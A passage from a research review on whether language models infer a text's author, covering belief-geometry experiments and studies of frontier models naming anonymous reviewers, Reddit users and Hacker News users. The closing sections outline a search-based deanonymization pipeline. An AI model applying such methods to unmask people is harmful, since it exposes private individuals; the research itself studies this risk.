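So some violations of the martingale property are temporary. But eventually satisfying the property is a weak requirement, as Kim and colleagues point out. A model that picked its first answer at random and then repeated it forever would satisfy it perfectly.

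Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, attribute deviations from Bayes' rule mainly to badly calibrated priors. On their account, models start with a wrong estimate of a coin's bias, then update on the flips broadly as the rule prescribes. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found faults in the updating too. They gave 100 flips, one at a time in a conversation, to seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The predictions moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. Some of the disagreement between the two papers may come from the format, because the smaller models behaved visibly differently when they got all the flips in one prompt.

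Another experiment by Samanta and colleagues is closer to inferring an author. A model saw up to 50 film ratings from a user belonging to one of four types and had to predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predicted ratings. Stating the inferred type explicitly when asking for a prediction could help. The models were bound to fall somewhat short of the Bayesian reference because they received only each type's average ratings, while the reference used the full distributions. Still, a model that can identify the user's type but doesn't use it to predict the rating is missing the step in the mixture formula that turns a posterior into a prediction.

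The order of the evidence is a separate problem. According to a summary in Filbry, Melo and Gal's *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that models are Bayesian only on average over different orderings of the context. That would explain why Bigelow and colleagues' formula fits averages so well, but the answer to a single prompt may still depend on which example came last.

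Filbry and colleagues tested the probabilities that models state when asked. Models generally broke Bayes' rule across the scenarios, but those that could reason at length did far better. They computed known posteriors exactly in a fictional protein-classification task and, when they could also run code, closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. However, a model's success at writing out Bayes' rule and applying it, as a statistician would, is little evidence of whether the same network weighs possible authors when it predicts the next word of a letter.

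### Why the training data matter

A Bayesian prediction depends on a prior, so very different predictions can count as Bayesian if the prior can be chosen freely enough. To test properly whether a model's predictions follow Bayes' rule, researchers have to fix the prior in advance. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by training small transformers from scratch on problems they had generated.

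Each problem has a hidden rule, a list of eight numbers w. The transformer sees up to 16 pairs of an input and an output, where the output is w·x plus some noise, and has to predict each output from the pairs before it. The training data contained a fixed number M of rules, all equally common. A Bayesian reader who knew exactly those M rules would predict with a weighted average of them, in which rule i has a weight proportional to

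exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the sum of rule i's squared errors on the pairs so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the mixture formula with the rules in the role of sources. A Bayesian reader who thought that any rule could occur, with values following a bell curve, would instead use ridge regression, a standard method that fits a new rule to the examples while keeping its numbers small.

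When trained on up to about 64 rules, the transformers matched the reader who knew the list, and did badly on rules that were not on it. As the number of rules rose, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and they began to solve problems with rules they had never seen. Training on more examples of each rule brought their predictions closer to those of the reader who knew the list up to a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules (about 16,000 to 33,000), and closer to ridge regression above it.

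Raventós and colleagues called the second kind of behaviour non-Bayesian because it is not the best possible prediction for the training data. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, see it as Bayesian with a broader prior. They distinguish a memorising predictor, which averages over the sources seen in training, from a generalising predictor, which averages over everything the process behind those sources could have produced. To predict which one a network will resemble, they apply Bayes' rule a second time, to training itself:

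log odds of memorising = γT^(1−α)·ΔL − C

T is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data. C is a penalty for its greater complexity, which they estimate by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. C rises with the diversity of the data because the memorising predictor needs a longer list of sources. Early in training, T is small, so the penalty outweighs the better fit and the network generalises. Later, the better fit can outweigh the penalty, and the network then loses some of its ability to handle new sources.

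Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on linear regression, a classification task and a task in which the network sees balls drawn from one of a set of urns and predicts the next ball. With three numbers fitted per setting, the formula reproduced the networks' predictions throughout training, explaining 97% of the variance in the regression task. They disagree with Raventós and colleagues about very diverse data. In the urn task, even networks trained on many urns kept moving slowly towards memorising, and the time this took grew faster than the number of urns. Wider networks memorised more readily.

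This helps explain why a network that Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts failed on five new ones. Five is far below any threshold of this kind, though their documents were of a different type. Real text has very many authors, most of whom wrote very little of it. If the same trade-off applies to language models, they would probably store some prolific sources individually and handle an unknown blogger by combining more general features, such as region, education and mood. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments used natural text.

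### Whether the network computes a posterior

In small, controlled settings, transformers can match exact posteriors closely. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports errors of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ bits on tasks where the correct posterior is known and memorising the answers is impossible. Simpler networks of similar capacity, without attention, had errors orders of magnitude larger. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that, in this line of work, success in controlled tasks does not establish that arbitrary natural-language prompts trigger Bayesian inference.

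Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test in a full-sized language model, in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The hidden variable is how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. They compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B, one fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its mistaken guesses in early rounds, and the other on the flights that users chose.

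| Agreement with the ideal assistant | Trained on the ideal assistant | Trained on users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommendations | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Recommendations after researchers insert a different belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Exact formula applied to the beliefs a probe reads out | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Probes could read the posterior over the user's preferences from the middle layers of both versions, more accurately in the one trained on the ideal assistant. To test whether the models used this posterior, Tsvilodub and colleagues overwrote part of the activations with the average pattern for a different preference, such as one for cheap flights. The version trained on the ideal assistant mostly changed or kept its recommendation as it should have, while the other version was close to chance (0.5 on this measure). Probes could still read the posterior in the upper layers, but inserting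 a different one there had no effect.

The last row of the table shows the results of applying the exact decision formula to the beliefs decoded from each version's activations. This hardly improved the results for the version trained on the ideal assistant, so its remaining errors come mostly from its beliefs rather than from how it uses them. The version trained on users' choices gained nine points, so its activations held information that it didn't use in its recommendations.

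A Bayesian reader can update a running posterior after each round or gather all the evidence at the end, and get the same result. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked parts of the model's attention to leave only one of these routes. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when the model could only gather evidence at the end, and to 0.56 when it could only pass along a running posterior. The model seems to rely more on gathering evidence at the end, but neither route alone accounts for its behavior.

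The experiment shows that a language model can represent something like a posterior and use it. However, the model was near chance on the task before fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces this ability. Pretraining also resembles the less successful of the two methods, because it rewards a model for predicting what actually came next. But pretraining uses vastly more data and may eventually produce better results in the same way.

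### Rival accounts

Several other explanations of in-context learning don't involve sources. One is that a transformer's layers do something like gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, on the examples in the prompt. Each layer would slightly improve a small temporary model of how inputs relate to outputs. In linear regression, this is hard to distinguish from Bayesian inference with a broad prior, because both produce much the same fitted line. The two accounts predict different results when the training data contain only a few rules. Gradient descent that started from nothing but the examples would not favour those rules, yet Raventós and colleagues' transformers did, though training might build the rules into the starting point. The 2023 coin-flip experiment of Bigelow and colleagues adds a little evidence against the gradient descent account, because they saw sudden switches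 rather than the steady improvement with more examples that it predicts.

Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. They can continue a repeated pattern without inferring who is writing. Wurgaft and colleagues treat them as an explanation of how a network carries out a strategy, which could be compatible with a Bayesian account of what the strategy achieves. The two explanations do compete if copying is meant to account for all of the behaviour. Simple copying cannot explain the persona experiments, where the right answer to a new statement was yes and no equally often. Copying the answers to the earlier statements closest in meaning might explain them. A better test would use a trait that is absent from the examples. If a prompt in British spelling that contains no dates makes a model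 write dates with the day first, the model cannot have copied the format from the prompt. Finding a compact summary of the examples in the activations, such as the task vectors that some researchers have extracted, would also favour inference over copying.

The third challenge comes from a 2022 experiment by Min and colleagues, who found that replacing the correct answers in a prompt's examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy on many classification tasks. If the examples teach the task, their answers should matter. Wies and colleagues' theory allows for this result, because the inputs alone can reveal the task. But random answers are also strong evidence for a source that answers at random. Suppose the normal source gets 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong. When half the answers in the prompt are wrong, each example favours a random source by about 1.2 bits on average. Over 16 examples,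 that adds up to about 19 bits, or odds of more than 500,000 to one.

But a reader who was almost sure that the answers were random would still lean very slightly towards the correct one, since a random source favours neither. Its confidence would fall sharply, but its most probable answer would stay the same. Accuracy counts only the most probable answer, so it cannot distinguish this reader from a model that ignores the answers altogether, though comparing the probabilities they assign could.

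Consistently wrong answers have a different effect, because they are evidence for a specific alternative labelling. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B financial sentences whose labels (positive, neutral and negative) they had systematically swapped. The model learned the swapped labels, though it needed many more examples than it did for the personas, and the log-odds formula predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.96. So the answers in a prompt do affect the model's predictions, and a strong prior for the labels' usual meaning would explain why it needed so many examples.

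The clearest way to distinguish inference over sources from other explanations would be to change the prior while keeping the prompt the same. Researchers could train two models on the same documents in different proportions, for example with one kind of author ten times as common, relative to another, in one set as in the other. If the models infer sources, then on a prompt that fits both kinds of author, the two models' log odds between those kinds should differ by the logarithm of ten, and this difference should stay the same as evidence accumulates. If the models only copy or fit the examples, there is no reason to expect that particular difference.

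## How a belief about the source is held in a network's activations

Tsvilodub and colleagues could read a posterior over a user's preferences from a model's activations. To hold a belief about a text's source in the same way, a network would have to store a weight for every candidate source in one list of numbers, alongside everything else it computes about the text. A simple geometric arrangement could do this, and researchers have found it in small networks for which they could calculate the correct beliefs.

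### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Suppose a text has three possible sources, and a network has a fixed vector for each of them: θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. If the sources have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the network can store the weighted average

w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃

The possible averages fill a triangle with the three vectors at its corners. A corner stands for certainty about one source, and the centre stands for equal weights. Along each side, the source at the opposite corner has zero weight. If the triangle has equal sides and a height of one, each source's weight is the distance from the point to the side opposite its corner.

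Suppose the textbook, the pet owners' forum and the parody that might contain "Cats sleep most of the day because" have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If each source gives its own most likely next word a probability of 0.7 and the other two sources' most likely words 0.1 each, the mixture formula gives the three words probabilities of 0.46, 0.28 and 0.16. To get this result from the point in the triangle, later layers only need to attach a prediction to each corner and average the predictions using the same weights.

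A belief over K sources needs at most K − 1 dimensions, so a belief over three sources fits in a two-dimensional triangle. Even the small transformers in these experiments have 64 or 128 activations at each position, which leaves plenty of room for the current word and other information.

### Belief-state geometry

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found such a triangle in a trained network. They trained a small transformer on strings of the letters A, B and C from a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. A reader who knows this process still has to work out which state it is in, and Shai and colleagues call the reader's posterior over the states the belief state. If η is the row of three weights and x is the next letter, the new belief state is

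η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Row i, column j of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new weights add up to one. The update is Bayes' rule with an extra step to account for the hidden state, which may change after every letter.

For this process, the belief states a reader can reach form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the three weights from the network's 64 activations, and the predicted points reproduced the fractal. As a check, they shuffled which belief state belonged to which text. The regression then put every point near the centre, so the regression alone could not have produced the fractal.

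A network trained on a second process stored more than its next prediction. The process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. A reader of these bits can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit but different ones for later bits. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues found the full pattern only when they combined the activations of all layers, because the last layer alone had lost some of it.

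Each of these networks learned a single process, so it had to infer that process's current hidden state but not which process had generated the text. Mathematically, a source is a hidden state that never changes, so the same geometry could represent it.

### Task vectors and the true posterior

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tested networks that must infer the source, which they call the task. They trained small transformers on three kinds of sequence. In the first, each source is a biased six-sided die and the sequence lists its rolls. In the second, each source is a regression rule, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments. In the third, each source is a Markov chain over six symbols, a table that gives the probability of each next symbol given the current one. Every sequence comes from one source, and the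 network is never told which.

For source k, the task vector is

θₖ = lim (E[hₜ | source k] − μₜ) as t → ∞

where hₜ is the activations at position t in some layer and μₜ is their average over all sources. In other words, a task vector is how far a source shifts the average activations once the text is long enough to identify it. With three sources, Yan and colleagues estimated these vectors from 1,024 sequences per source and tested four properties:

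- P0: after a long text, the activations depend almost entirely on the source and the current token.
- P1: these two influences simply add up, so hₜ ≈ μₜ + θ_source + ν(xₜ), where ν(xₜ) is a vector for the current token.
- P2: after a shorter text, a mixture replaces the single task vector, so hₜ ≈ μₜ + Σₖ βₜₖθₖ + ν(xₜ), where the coefficients βₜₖ are never negative and add up to one.
- P3: each coefficient βₜₖ is approximately the true posterior probability of source k.

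P3 matters most because P2 alone would allow the coefficients to be any weights. The table shows the results for a middle layer of the Markov-chain network, with random vectors of the same length for comparison.

| | Task vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the mixture to the activations (R²) | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fit of the coefficients to the true posterior (R²) | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Positions where both favour the same source | 100% | 72% |
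| Distance between coefficients and posterior (0 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.61 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average and the current token already explain much of the variation. The other rows are strong evidence for P3. Yan and colleagues also recovered nearly the same vectors by clustering the activations without the source labels.

They then tested whether the network uses these coefficients. They replaced the mixture in the activations with one whose weights they chose at random, and compared the network's output with the prediction those weights imply. In the Markov-chain network, the divergence between output and prediction (zero if they are identical) fell from 0.23 without the replacement to 0.06 with it. When they swapped two corners of the triangle, the divergence fell only to 0.14, so the positions of the individual corners matter. Steering to the single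 most probable source, instead of the mixture, gave 0.09. So this network can turn a mixed belief into a correspondingly mixed prediction, which the persona experiments could not establish.

The mixture fits the activations best in the middle layers. In the last two layers of the Markov-chain network, the fit fell to 0.60 and 0.52. The activations there mostly encode the next-token prediction, and the source no longer adds a separate contribution to the token's. A probe on the final layer could therefore miss a belief that the network held and used a few layers earlier.

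### Recognising a known source and adapting to a new one

A network can use a triangle of stored sources only if the writer is one of them. Faced with a new die, it needs to estimate the die's bias from the rolls. If every possible bias is equally likely beforehand, the correct probability that face a comes next is

(nₐ + 1) / (t + 6)

where nₐ is the number of times that face has appeared in t rolls. After four sixes in ten rolls, the probability of another six is 5/16, or about 0.31. This is the generalising predictor of Wurgaft and colleagues, applied to dice.

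To see when each method appears, Yan and colleagues trained networks on three common sources, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 rare ones, which supplied the rest. With few rare sources, the networks chose from a list of known sources. With many, they came closer to the method that can estimate any source. For a Markov-chain network of the usual width, the change came at roughly 150 rare sources. It happened mainly because adding rare sources left less data for each one. When the researchers gave every rare source a constant share of the training data, the network kept choosing from its list even with 256 of them. This fits Raventós and colleagues' finding that more examples of each rule favour memorising, up to a threshold.

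The network inferred new sources along directions almost perpendicular to the triangle's plane. Yan and colleagues proved that this inference has to leave the plane, under some conditions on how smoothly the network turns activations into predictions, because a biased die has five independent probabilities and two dimensions can't keep all the possible dice far enough apart. The proof doesn't require a right angle, and any two small sets of directions in 128 dimensions are likely to be nearly perpendicular by chance. But early in training, the direction that mattered most for new sources overlapped with the triangle's plane five to nine times as much as expected by chance. The overlap fell to chance level as the network learned to handle new sources.

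Interventions separated the two methods. In the Markov-chain network, suppressing the triangle's plane removed 132% of the network's gain from context on the common sources, but only 13% on new ones. (The loss can exceed 100% because the intervention subtracts more than the plane's whole contribution.) Suppressing the best set of directions outside the plane removed nearly all the gain on new sources and 2% of the gain on common ones. In the later layers, those directions largely encoded running counts of which symbol had followed which.

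The separation was incomplete, because the activations for a new source also recorded which of the common sources it resembled. If language models work similarly, an unknown blogger's text might produce activations that represent both a blend of familiar types of writer and, separately, the blogger's own habits. No experiment has tested this on real authors.

### When the past has no short summary

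The dice and Markov chains suit this theory because the source and the current token are enough to predict the next token. Yan and colleagues also built a case where these are not enough. Each source was one of the 16,796 possible strings of 20 correctly nested brackets, such as "(()())…", scattered in order among random digits. What can come next depends on all the brackets so far, which can be many positions apart.

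P0 failed in this case. The network kept the whole history of brackets instead of compressing it into a running count of unclosed ones. The history left only 2 to 4% of the variation in the network's activations unexplained, while the count left 58 to 84% unexplained. For chains that depend on up to the last ten tokens, the properties mostly held once the analysis took that many tokens into account, so a longer memory is not a problem in itself.

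A compact summary of the source can probably capture some features of real documents but not others. An author's taste for short sentences affects the text in much the same way throughout, but the ending of a detective story depends on particular clues from many pages earlier. Yan and colleagues leave open which kinds of natural text allow such a summary.

### From toy sources to pretrained models

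Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using three personas: a psychopath, someone interested in science, and an agreeable person. Each prompt listed up to 128 statements by one persona and ended with "Another statement about myself:". They expressed the activations at this last line as a mixture of three persona vectors built from other statements. For the psychopath, the coefficient rose as follows.

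| Statements in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on the psychopath | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Fit of the triangle to the activations (R²) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

Results were similar for the other two personas and for a second model. When the prompt used questions and answers instead, the coefficients also correlated at 0.92 with the log odds of the model's answers, so the coefficients are related to behaviour.

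Nobody can say whether 0.60 is the right belief after 16 statements, because the personas' priors and likelihoods are unknown, as they are for any real text. Yan and colleagues therefore call the persona result qualitative.

The coefficient may not be a posterior, however. A reader choosing among only these three personas would probably be almost certain well before the sixteenth statement. The persona vectors come from prompts with 128 statements, so part of the coefficient's rise may reflect the prompt approaching that length. In prompts that combine two personas' statements, the coefficient roughly follows the proportion of each, as a running average of the content would. The researchers did not steer the model along these vectors, so the experiment does not show that the model's predictions depend on them.

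One way to get an exact posterior from a pretrained model is to give it artificial text. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed for the study. The models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, presumably as they worked out the process, and then levelled off. Probes on later letters recovered the belief over the hidden states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. Replacing this belief with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse. For most combinations of model and process, a simple readout from the activations also predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did, so the models encoded more about the hidden state than they used. But Balcells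 and colleagues had selected processes that the models predict well, and thousands of random-looking letters are unlike anything an author would write.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, studied a task closer to recognising a writer. He had a language model write ordinary-looking text while he steered it along one of eight unrelated directions. About every 20 tokens, he switched to a neighbouring direction on a ring. He knew the model's exact probabilities, so he could calculate the true posterior over the eight directions. He then trained a second model, with 110 million parameters, on about 100 million tokens of this text.

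The best probe on the new model reached an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal reader and 12.5% for guessing. A model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random reached an R² of 0.41, so most of the result came from recognising each direction's effect on the words rather than learning the order in which the directions change. Jerpelea's planted variable resembles an author's style in that each token carries very little evidence about it. The experiment suggests that a model can accumulate such faint evidence in realistic text, though far from perfectly. It did not test whether the model uses the accumulated evidence in its predictions.

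Searching a large model for triangles without knowing the sources in advance is harder still. According to *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), several features that each respond to a different range of one variable can form a triangle without encoding a mixture. Only one candidate in that paper's search had support from both prediction and intervention.

Size is a further obstacle, because a vector of 4,096 activations cannot give each of a million authors an independent corner.

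### Genre and mood in stories

Related sources should also lie close together in the activations, but this can't be tested with randomly drawn dice. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied it using emotions and genres in short synthetic stories. After each sentence, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate from 0 to 10 how well a concept applied to the story so far. Probes could predict these ratings from the activations of a model that had read the story but not the question. The typical error was about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both emotions and genres.

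The ratings trace a path on a map with a few dimensions as the story proceeds. In one story, the path goes from the happy region to the sad one and back as the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped there and rescues them. The researchers made one map from the ratings and another from the activations. The distances between concepts on the two maps correlated at 0.92 for emotions and 0.89 for genres.

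The ratings that Bigelow and colleagues call beliefs are not probabilities. A reader who is certain that a story is moderately sad would give the same 5 out of 10 as a reader who can't tell whether it is a tragedy or a comedy. Sadness is also as much a property of a story's events as of its source. The genre results bear more directly on how a model represents document types, although they don't show that it holds a posterior over them.

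Steering the model towards one concept also changed others. Steering towards sadness, for example, raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The closer two concepts were on the map, the more steering towards one tended to raise the other, with a correlation of 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres. Similarity in meaning cannot be the only cause, because steering also had large side effects among six arbitrary concepts. If authors' traits overlap in the same way, steering a model towards an older writer may also change how educated or formal the writer seems.

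## What models can tell about an author from a text

The most direct way to find out what a model has inferred about an author is to ask it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed leading models one text at a time and asked whether a person or an AI wrote it, which company's AI it was, and which person. The models had no web access, no writing samples and no list of candidates, so everything they knew about possible authors came from training. All of them were post-trained assistants, prompted to give an answer and list their evidence.

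### Person, company and name

Desai and colleagues tested how well AI systems recognise AI-generated text, using 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts produced entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector trained for this task, also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. The researchers also tested separately whether models could tell who had come up with a text's ideas and who had written the words. On a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the words 94% of the time and about the ideas 97% of the time. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right about the words 55% of the time and about the ideas 54% of the time.

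At the second level, 34 models from 11 companies wrote 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35% of the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% and 20%, and Gemini 4 Argon 98% and 12%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59% on the three big companies and almost 0% on the others. The near-perfect scores are partly due to how often the models guess the big companies. Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% of the time when it answered "OpenAI".

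Some of these errors are informative. Fable 5.2 recognised 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but none by the later Kimi K3, and attributed nearly all of K3's texts to Claude. According to a US government advisory, Moonshot trained K3 on data from a Claude model. A separate analysis of word frequencies and punctuation also placed K3 closest to Claude. If the advisory is right, Fable 5.2 named the wrong author but detected Claude's influence on K3's texts.

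At the third level, the models had to name a person. The largest set of texts was 15,136 anonymous peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One of the researchers had helped run the conference and had ethics approval to study the reviews. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The other sets were recent public writing and reviews that six people contributed from their own files. The table shows the percentage of texts that each model attributed to the right person.

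| | Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55 | 49 | 38 | 22 | 5 |
| Contributed reviews | 398 | 56 | 41 | 41 | 9 | 3 |
| Signed journal reviews | 1,559 | 21 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| Language-technology papers | 120 | 46 | 35 | 32 | 23 | 8 |
| Stories | 206 | 32 | 20 | 19 | 23 | 2 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31 | 17 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

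For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. Pangram labels about half of the journal reviews as AI-written, and excluding those reviews raises Fable 5.2's score from 21% to 39%. The comparison between models is slightly uneven because Fable 5.2 and DeepSeek ran at a higher reasoning setting than the others.

On Reddit, a site of topic-based forums, the models had to give the username of the person who wrote a comment. Fable 5.2 gave the correct username for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year. Very active people count for more in this figure because they wrote more of the comments. Fable 5.2 correctly named 26% of 860 account holders for at least one comment.

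Each model also gave a confidence level for its answers. Fable 5.2 was underconfident on the public texts, with an average confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%. A quarter of its answers had a confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were right. DeepSeek's average confidence was 43% and its accuracy 5%. Stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to an ideal reader's posterior, but in the better models it separates good guesses from bad ones.

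### Which authors the models recognise

Models mostly recognise people whose writing probably appeared often in their training data. Fable 5.2 named the author of 2% of comments by people with no earlier activity in the forum, 13% of comments by people with up to 50 posts, and 54% of comments by people with 201 to 500 posts. It identified the author of every story by a writer whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on the review site Goodreads, but of only 4% of stories by writers with no Goodreads profile.

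Outsiders can't check how much of a person's writing was in these models' training data, so Desai and colleagues had each model rate, from 0 to 3, how well it knew a person given only a name or username. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed none of the ICML reviews by people it had rated 0 and 76% of those by people it had rated 3. For Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings were a better predictor of which accounts it would identify than the accounts' posting activity was. For the ICML reviewers, the best measure that didn't come from the model was how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in an open training dataset. It correlated only weakly (0.31) with Fable 5.2's success.

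Familiarity with an author could help in two ways. A prolific author has a higher prior, and a model trained on more of that author's writing can also better estimate how likely they are to have written a given text. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers on public texts named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. If the models relied only on the prior, they would name famous people for everything and make such errors often, so they must also use information about how these people write or what they write about.

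Extra reasoning before answering helps a model most with authors who are only slightly familiar to it. Desai and colleagues varied the reasoning setting on 442 Reddit comments. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest, while for very familiar accounts it stayed between 88% and 90%. Gemini 4 Argon still named 71% of the very familiar accounts with its reasoning switched off, although the prompt had it write out its observations. Recognising a well-known writer seems to take little reasoning. This matters for prediction because a base model continuing a document has no separate stage for reasoning about who wrote it.

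### Topic and style

A model can name a paper's author without recognising anyone's prose, by knowing who works on the problem. Desai and colleagues tested this with Opus 5.5 on 34 recent papers that Pangram labels human. When they gave the model five keywords and asked it to name two researchers in the area, it named a co-author for 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When they gave it the full text and asked who wrote the paper, the figure was 76%.

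Topic therefore accounts for much of the success on papers. The remaining gap of about eight papers need not come from style, since a full text also contains more detailed ideas and citations.

Topic explains much less of the models' success at identifying journal reviewers. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 28% of the time from the review, but only 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review. Many experts could review a given paper, so its subject does little to narrow down the reviewer. But a review's content can also reveal who wrote it. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the 106 reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, and for 17% of the others. For one signed review that it attributed correctly, its explanation listed the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view about economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly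 non-native syntax.

To test the role of style, the researchers also had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author harder to identify without changing the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to 16% on the contributed reviews and from 17% to 10% on Reddit, but only from 35% to 31% on papers. Wording seems to matter a great deal in reviews and very little in papers. But a rewrite can also blur revealing details, so the drop may overstate the role of style.

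Desai and colleagues ran none of these controls on the ICML reviews, because doing so would have required a change to their ethics approval, so nobody knows how much of the 55% comes from style. The closest comparison is the contributed reviews, which come from only six people. The distinction matters less for predicting text, since an author's interests and habits of phrasing both affect what comes next.

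### Kelsey Piper's tests, and refusals

In an earlier set of tests, in April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted her own unpublished writing on different topics into several chatbots, as she describes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a political column, while ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT also identified her from the film review and the application essay.

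Piper had turned off the chatbot's memory, and a friend got the same result on his own computer. Still, we can't estimate an error rate from one well-known writer testing her own work. Some of the topics were also less neutral than they look, since she had written publicly about education and about taking part in debates, which was the subject of the essay. One reader suggested that Claude had learned that Piper likes to set this kind of puzzle, which would raise the prior probability that she was the author, whatever the text said. That could explain some of her results, but it is unlikely to explain how later models identified thousands of ICML reviewers.

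Another reader at first got Alexander and Yglesias as answers. He then noticed that both were on a list of favourite writers saved in his settings, which the software adds to the prompt. After he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper. The guess evidently depended on the whole prompt, including names unrelated to the passage.

Other people who tried the test on themselves got mixed results. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised some very minor bloggers from a few paragraphs, but recognised others only when the subject matter revealed who they were. Several testers found that its successor, Opus 4.8, refused more often or failed on passages like those 4.7 had identified correctly.

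A refusal is weak evidence that a model has not recognised the author. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the same 500 Reddit comments and the same short question in two ways. Through Anthropic's programming interface, it refused 77 times and named the right account 157 times. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it refused 443 times and named the right account 22 times. Most of these refusals mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person. The model's knowledge of the authors was the same in both cases.

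### Finding an author by search

A model that has never read an author's work can still identify them if it can search the web. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers had a model summarise each person's posts and remove names, links and usernames. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong person in 25. Each profile cost $1 to $4.

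For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues split the work into four steps:

1. A model extracts facts about each person from their posts, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the candidates whose numbers are closest.
3. A model compares the best candidates in detail and picks one, or none.
4. A confidence score decides whether to report the match.

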